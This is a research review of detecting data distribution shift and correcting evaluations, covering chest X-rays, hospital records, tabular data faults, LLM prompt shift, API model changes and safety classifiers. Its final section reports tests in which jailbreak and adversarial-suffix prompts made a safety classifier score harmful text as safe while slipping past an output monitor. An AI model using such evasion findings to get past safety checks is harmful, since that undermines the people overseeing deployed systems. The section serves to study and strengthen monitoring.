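The pandemic caused a large shift with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked the performance of a neural network that predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and ran three detectors that need no labels. Each detector applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, the first to an autoencoder's 512-number summary of each image, the second to the network's 14 outputs, and the third to both.

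For the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. When there were too few patients, they lengthened the periods. The network's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The combined detector raised alarms after COVID-19 arrived and after the first wave ended, both times with a delay. The main pandemic result covers only this detector, so it doesn't show whether the images or the outputs alone would have been enough. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so an isolated alarm could be due to chance.

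The change could be important even though the AUROC was stable. The network had a category for lung opacity, a common sign of COVID-19, but none for the disease itself. It could therefore classify its 14 findings correctly without identifying COVID-19, the diagnosis doctors most needed.

Kore and colleagues then created smaller shifts by replacing part of a target sample of 4,000 X-rays with patients from a single group. The combined detector was usually more sensitive than the image-based one, and the output-based detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. Sensitivity varied greatly between groups. The combined detector raised an alarm when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% when the replacements were patients over 65.

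Group size may explain some of this. Young adults were 6% of all patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, and the 30% replacement raised their share only to about 73%. But group size can't explain all of it, because the detectors were more sensitive to extra inpatients, who were 57% of patients, than to extra outpatients, who were 19%.

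Sample size mattered even more. With 4,000 X-rays, the combined detector detected an increase in male patients only when 40% of the X-rays were replaced, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70% if half of the patients were men originally. With 500 X-rays, it never detected the increase, and the p-value stayed above 0.1. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. The pandemic was detectable with only 500 X-rays, probably because it changed much more than the mix of patients. X-rays showed new patterns, and people with other illnesses stayed away.

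Average performance can also hide changes for particular diseases or patients. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but F1 for some individual findings changed more. Singh, Xia and colleagues also observe that performance rarely falls uniformly across subgroups in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025).

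Kore and colleagues point out another way labelled samples can mislead. Suppose the developers of the photograph classifier label 80 clear and 20 blurred photos every month because that was once the usual mix. The measured accuracy will stay near 90% even after blurred photos rise to 70% of what users send. A detector on the inputs would show that the sampling plan is out of date.

### Hospital records

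Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, ran a similar study on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They first tried several detectors on artificial shifts and chose an MMD test on the model's outputs.

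The detector found shifts between age groups and between patients from nursing homes and other patients. It also found changes at one hospital in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). It found no shift between men and women, and none when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage. It found a shift between academic and community hospitals in only one direction.

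Comparing the whole period with earlier years did not reveal a shift from the pandemic, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling many months can dilute a brief change, but a short window leaves fewer patients for each test.

Most of the detected shifts coincided with some loss of performance. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.23 for patients with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals had mixed effects. AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger ones, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell for both groups.

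Subasri and colleagues tested only remedies that used labels. Training on all seven hospitals raised average AUROC by about 0.04, and updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

Both hospital studies replayed old data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of a shared monitoring service, notes that few recent reports describe monitoring systems in actual operation.

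### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

A detector can respond to changes that a model ignores. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two existing chest X-ray networks. Each network summarises an image as a list h of 1,024 features, and its last layer computes the raw scores for five diseases as

z = Wh + b.

The five scores are Wh + b, where h is the vector of 1,024 features, so adding a change δ to h leaves every score the same if Wδ = 0. This holds for 1,019 independent directions. In a stricter version, the researchers changed the features in a direction that left all 18 of each network's outputs the same. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, and a test on the five scores raised none.

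The images were also altered in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score test in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features was in directions that have no effect on the five scores.

In a follow-up with two other networks, Badea and colleagues changed the features in a direction that did affect the scores. The score test detected all four of the larger changes, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, while the feature test detected none. However, monitoring only the scores is not always better.

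The best signal for predicting harm depended on how harm was measured. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the best signal was the change in average predicted probability. Predictions based on it were off by 0.007, compared with 0.015 for assuming the average harm under other alterations. For loss of AUROC, the same signal did worse than assuming the average, and the MMD value for the features did best.

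The image changes were artificial. The two original networks had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75, but the follow-up networks exceeded that minimum and gave the same result for changes that don't affect the scores.

### When a data fault looks like a new population

Some shifts come from how an organisation records its data. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations*. The data fell into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, even though the researchers had mapped both systems to common categories. The performance of models that predicted death in hospital also differed between the two periods. The study covers only one abrupt change in 12 yearly batches,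 so it can't establish how well such patterns would predict a loss of performance elsewhere.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* examines what happens when recording faults and population changes occur together. Its main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls when users listen less, and it falls in the same way when the system fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros. The researchers simulated both causes and measured the average error of the estimated F1 score.

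| What changed | No correction | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact for the population change and worse than no correction for the fault. The pattern was the opposite for optimal transport, which gives each target input the labels of the source inputs paired with it. This is right if the records have changed but the people have not.

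Weights can move a score in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of users in the source are inactive, and 60% of inactive users and 10% of active users leave. The model predicts that users with zero recorded activity will leave and all others will stay. F1 is twice the number of correctly predicted leavers, divided by the number of predicted leavers plus the number of actual leavers. Per 100 users, the model predicts 10 leavers, 6 of them correctly, and 15 users actually leave, so F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 15) = 0.48.

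Now the matching fails for a random half of the users. Recorded activity is zero for 55 users in 100, of whom 45 are really active. The model predicts that all 55 will leave, but only 10.5 do, and the total number of leavers is still 15. F1 falls to 2 × 10.5 / (55 + 15) = 0.30. Reweighting treats all 55 as inactive and applies the 60% leaving rate to them, so it estimates an F1 of 0.71. The fault has changed P(y | x) for the recorded inputs, although the users behave as before.

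The proposed remedy has three steps:

1. Identify the fault from the system's own records, such as a log of failed matches, and reproduce it on the labelled source data.
2. Estimate importance weights using only features that the fault did not affect.
3. Run the model on the altered source data and compute the weighted score.

In the example, setting activity to zero for a random half of the source users gives the correct F1 of 0.30. No weights are needed because the population has not changed.

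The researchers tested the method on the TableShift data and on real records of subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, to which they added simulated faults. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

| Data and fault | Measure | No correction | Reweighting | Fault reproduced, then reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
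| Subscriptions, missing values | F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | Accuracy | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Subscriptions, outdated values | F1 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Loans, missing values | F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Loans, missing values | Accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Reproducing the fault helped in every row, though making no correction was still best for F1 on the loans. For taxi trips with altered scales or categories, reweighting reduced the error in the estimated mean absolute error by only 2%, while the combined method reduced it by 90%. Rescaled values may hardly occur in the source data, and if so, no weighting of source examples can represent them.

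The method can also estimate how much each repair would help. In one week of a simulated 12-week deployment with five faults, the most valuable repair was correcting a currency conversion. The combined method identified this repair, but under an estimate that ignored the population change, it appeared slightly harmful. In another week, matching failed for many users, but fixing it would have helped little.

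These tests assumed that the developers knew which faults had occurred. When four faults occurred at once, the combined method beat reweighting on every data set and measure once the developers had identified one. Weights based only on unaffected features can also miss real changes. If activity records are out of date, weights based on age and country can't reflect a fall in activity among people of the same age and country. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the method missed a sharp drop in F1 that occurred even without the added faults. The share of users who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

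### Why simulated and real results differ

The simulated covariate shift in SKADA-Bench keeps the labelling the same, but the real source-target pairs may not. If those pairs resemble the ones in WhyShift, where conditional shift caused most of the large drops, even perfect weights would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. A lack of overlap between source and target would produce the same disappointing results. SKADA-Bench includes target labels, so researchers could use a decomposition such as DISDE to measure the conditional shift where source and target overlap.

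Benchmarks such as TableShift select tasks with a significant drop in accuracy, so they tend to contain harder shifts than a typical month of use. Reweighting did well in the census experiments that tested PAPE, where each model was tested within one state on data from only a year or two after the labelled sample. Reweighting may therefore work better for routine changes over time than the benchmarks suggest, at least for tables with few columns.

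The kind of shift matters for detection. *Failing Loudly* mostly altered the images themselves, whereas Kore and colleagues' artificial shifts changed only which patients were in the sample and left each X-ray unaltered. This subtler change may explain why even thousands of X-rays were sometimes too few to detect it.

False alarms are also easier to count in a simulation, where researchers know when nothing has changed. Badea and colleagues measured false alarms on random samples from a single collection of images. In a hospital, two consecutive months always differ slightly because of seasons, staff and equipment. Researchers who replay old data usually judge an alarm by whether it coincides with a known event, so they can easily attribute a chance alarm to the pandemic or a new blood test. A hospital could get a more useful estimate of false alarms by running the detector on past periods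 when labelled cases showed stable performance.

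## Do these methods carry over to large language models?

The formulas for covariate shift apply to any kind of input. For a large language model, x is a prompt and f(x) is the model's response. The hard parts are estimating the weights and knowing what counts as a correct answer.

A prompt is free text and has no columns to compare, so evaluators usually convert it to an embedding. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that common embedding models produce 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers per prompt, and that estimated density ratios can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large. Small shifts add up across dimensions, as in the earlier example with 100 features. If the dimensions were independent and each mean moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with 384-dimensional embeddings would be worth about 21 prompts from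 users. With 1,024 dimensions, it would be worth practically none.

Overlap is hard to judge because almost every prompt is unique. An evaluator can only check whether each kind of prompt occurs in the benchmark, and the answer depends on how narrowly they define each kind. A benchmark might have hundreds of Python questions but none that includes 3,000 lines of the user's own code.

The label is often a verdict by a person or another model, and it can change when the judge does. Jung, Lee and colleagues examined votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026). When one response to a maths prompt was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They also picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons where the prompt was just a greeting. More careful voters would produce different scores for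 the same prompts and responses. If the prompt is the only input, this is a conditional shift, which weighting the prompts can't correct.

One remedy is to treat the judges' characteristics as inputs too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a doubly robust estimator for cases where both the content and the raters differ between source and target. In its simulations with safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the content accounted for more of the covariate shift than the raters did.

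### How much do real prompts shift?

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the first prompt and response of each English conversation and built 192 pairs of source and target data, an approach they call LENS. In 64 pairs, the target prompts came from a later period than the source prompts. In 56, they came from a different group of users, defined by when they started using the service and how often they used it. In the other 72, they came from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of California.

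They measured the shift mainly with MAUVE, which sorts the embedded prompts into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two samples. Its value is near 1 when the samples are alike and near 0 when they have little in common. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of the 27 source data sets, which gave 81 models. GPT-4o compared each model's responses to 100 target prompts per pair with those of an "oracle", the same pretrained model fine-tuned on data from the target, and judged which response was better.

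| What differed | Average MAUVE | Source-trained model lost | Source-trained model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The source-trained models lost 73% of all comparisons on average. This figure measures how often the judge preferred the oracle's answer, not how far accuracy fell. The loss rate would be 100% even if both models answered every question correctly, as long as the judge slightly preferred the oracle's style each time. The experiment also never scored one model on both source and target prompts, so it doesn't measure how far a test score would fall after deployment.

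Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that were not ties, or about 41% at the rates observed over time. The actual loss rate of 44% is only slightly worse, perhaps partly because the two training sets shared much of their data. For a test in month 5, for example, one model might train on months 0 to 2 and the oracle on months 0 to 5. The loss rate did rise as the gap between training and test prompts grew.

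The losses between user groups and places are far too large to be due to chance, but MAUVE doesn't explain them. User groups differed less than time periods by this measure, yet the source-trained models lost about twice as often, possibly because the oracle had trained on other prompts by the same users. High-volume users often sent variations of one template, and removing exact duplicates would leave these in. Language may also have contributed to the losses between places, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

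The fine-tuned models had 7, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 to 10,000 examples each. Developers of frontier models use much larger and more varied data, so leaving out one city's prompts would probably make far less difference. The 14-billion-parameter model lost as often as the 7-billion one, but that range of sizes is too narrow to show a trend. The MAUVE values are more relevant to frontier models because they describe what people sent to a leading chatbot. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. A benchmark of short questions from 2023 would have under-represented these later prompts.

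### Reweighting a benchmark to the prompts users send

The simplest way to correct a benchmark score is to weight by topic, which works like weighting the photographs by blur. Suppose a model gets 80% of programming prompts right and 60% of all others, so it scores 66% on a benchmark with 30% programming prompts. If 80% of a software company's prompts are about programming, the corrected score for that company is 76%. The company only has to sort a sample of its prompts by topic, but it has to assume that its programming prompts are about as hard as the benchmark's.

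Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts from 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models into topics. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, an algorithm grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and the researchers used another language model to help arrange the clusters into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. The ranking of models within a category usually resembled the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for the three closest categories but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that category. Some of the smaller changes in rank are probably due to chance, since each model has fewer than 100 votes per category on average.

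One interface lets users choose and weight categories and see the resulting ranking. Ten practitioners tried it, but nobody checked whether the new rankings predicted how well the models would do on the practitioners' own prompts.

Reweighting a benchmark doesn't always change which model comes out best. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, in three ways. The best model scored 79.7% when every subject counted equally, 79.6% when every question did, and 77.6% when scientific and quantitative subjects counted double. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the researchers chose all three mixes, and a real company's mix could be much more extreme.

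Embeddings can replace topic categories that are too coarse. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reduced the embeddings of MMLU questions to six principal components and estimated the density ratio with a relative version of least-squares fitting. After reweighting, comparisons between models on clinical-knowledge questions closely matched those on college-medicine questions. Noticeable differences remained when medical genetics was the target.

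Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, tried to predict scores on one programming benchmark from another. They embedded the prompts, fitted a neural density model to each benchmark, and used the ratio of the two densities as weights, capped at the 90th percentile. They tested four CodeLlama models, scoring how closely the models' code resembled reference solutions. The predictions were off by 1.1 percentage points on average.

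This result is less impressive than it sounds. A linear regression was off by 1.7 points, and its errors in one direction were almost exactly the reverse of those in the other. This would happen if the regression simply predicted the source benchmark's average score, so the uncorrected score was probably already within about 1.7 points of the target score. At the other four caps that Shi and colleagues tried, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points. They chose the cap after comparing these errors, which a developer without target scores can't do. With only 100 prompts from each benchmark, one prediction was off by 17 points.

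More recent work develops the statistics. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a "deployment-weighted" score under covariate shift and uses inexpensive automatic signals to make it more precise. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) works with preference data and reports how well a domain classifier separates source from target, along with checks on the balance and size of the weights. But there is still very little evidence from the test that matters most to a developer, which is to reweight a benchmark to match real users' prompts and then label a sample of those prompts to check the corrected score.

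### When the model changes instead of the prompts

All of these corrections assume that the model stays the same. Xie points out that drift in a deployed system can also come from changes to the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves, or its refusal policy. Companies that send prompts to a model through a provider's API may not know when such changes happen. Once the model has changed, reweighting the old model's test results cannot produce the new model's results.

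Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect such changes by repeatedly sending the same prompt, the letter "x", and requesting one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Since the prompt never changes, a lasting change in the output must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. Many APIs can also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the token itself.

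These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other people's. The method therefore averages them over several requests before and after a possible change. For each token i, let āᵢ be the average before and b̄ᵢ the average after. The statistic is

S = average over tokens of |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

If the averages for three tokens change from −0.5, −1.2 and −2.6 to −0.6, −1.0 and −2.9, S is 0.2. A permutation test shows whether a difference this large could be due to chance.

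To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and sent each version ten requests per test. The AUROC, here the probability that S is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, was 0.915. Asking 100 algebra questions gave 0.878, and a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on longer responses gave 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two results overlap, but at GPT-4.1's prices, sending one "x" an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer responses.

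The method could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, because one LoRA step changed the measured model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 real endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers flagged a change when S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, rather than by using p-values. This rule was meant to avoid false alarms at endpoints with noisy outputs. Nobody confirmed the individual changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one of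 them said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. One of the 37 appeared to be only a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text. After an alarm, it makes sense to run the benchmark again, which the developers can do without new labels if the answers are already known.

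### Shift detection for safety classifiers

Many deployed language models have a *safety classifier*, a second model that scores each prompt for harmful content. Its output is a single number, so it is simpler to monitor than free text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested four of these classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

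Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. The table shows the average number of new prompts before an alarm.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
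| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful text in a long harmless context | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Real jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Prompts with adversarial suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Every one of the 800 shifted streams eventually caused an alarm. Leong counted 86.8% as valid detections, because in the others the alarm came before the shift or a matching stream without a shift also caused one. The slowest combination took about four times as long as the fastest, so a delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to another. (The third row mostly measures detection of the harmless context, because the software cut off the harmful text in many of these prompts.)

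These shifts were easy to detect because the stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a working classifier should score higher. An alarm therefore doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. When only part of the traffic changed, that part had to be at least 20% of the total for the KS monitor to detect the shift 80% of the time, and detection then took about 365 prompts.

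The monitor of DeBERTa's scores did worst when the classifier failed. Leong selected 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score harmful text as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Any test on a model's own outputs can miss inputs for the same reason.

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts raised the monitor's false-alarm rate. After calibration on one source of these prompts, the rate for DeBERTa was 4.3%, but it rose to 23.4% on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%.

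Leong also tried to correct the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm, using a simplified form of weighted conformal prediction. A domain classifier estimated the weights from embeddings with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. For three of the four safety classifiers, the domain classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every calibration example the minimum weight. Because the weights were all equal, they corrected nothing, even though the effective sample size was at its maximum of 300.

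Overfitting caused at least part of this. When Leong randomly split harmless prompts into two groups for Text-Moderation, the domain classifier was right on 94% of its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data. On jailbreak prompts, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets that contained the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again.

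Even the improved figures are hard to interpret. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the two groups did not overlap, and one cannot learn how a classifier scores harmful prompts by reweighting harmless ones. Coverage may have risen only because the prediction sets grew, since a set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" is always right. Leong did not measure how many sets contained both.
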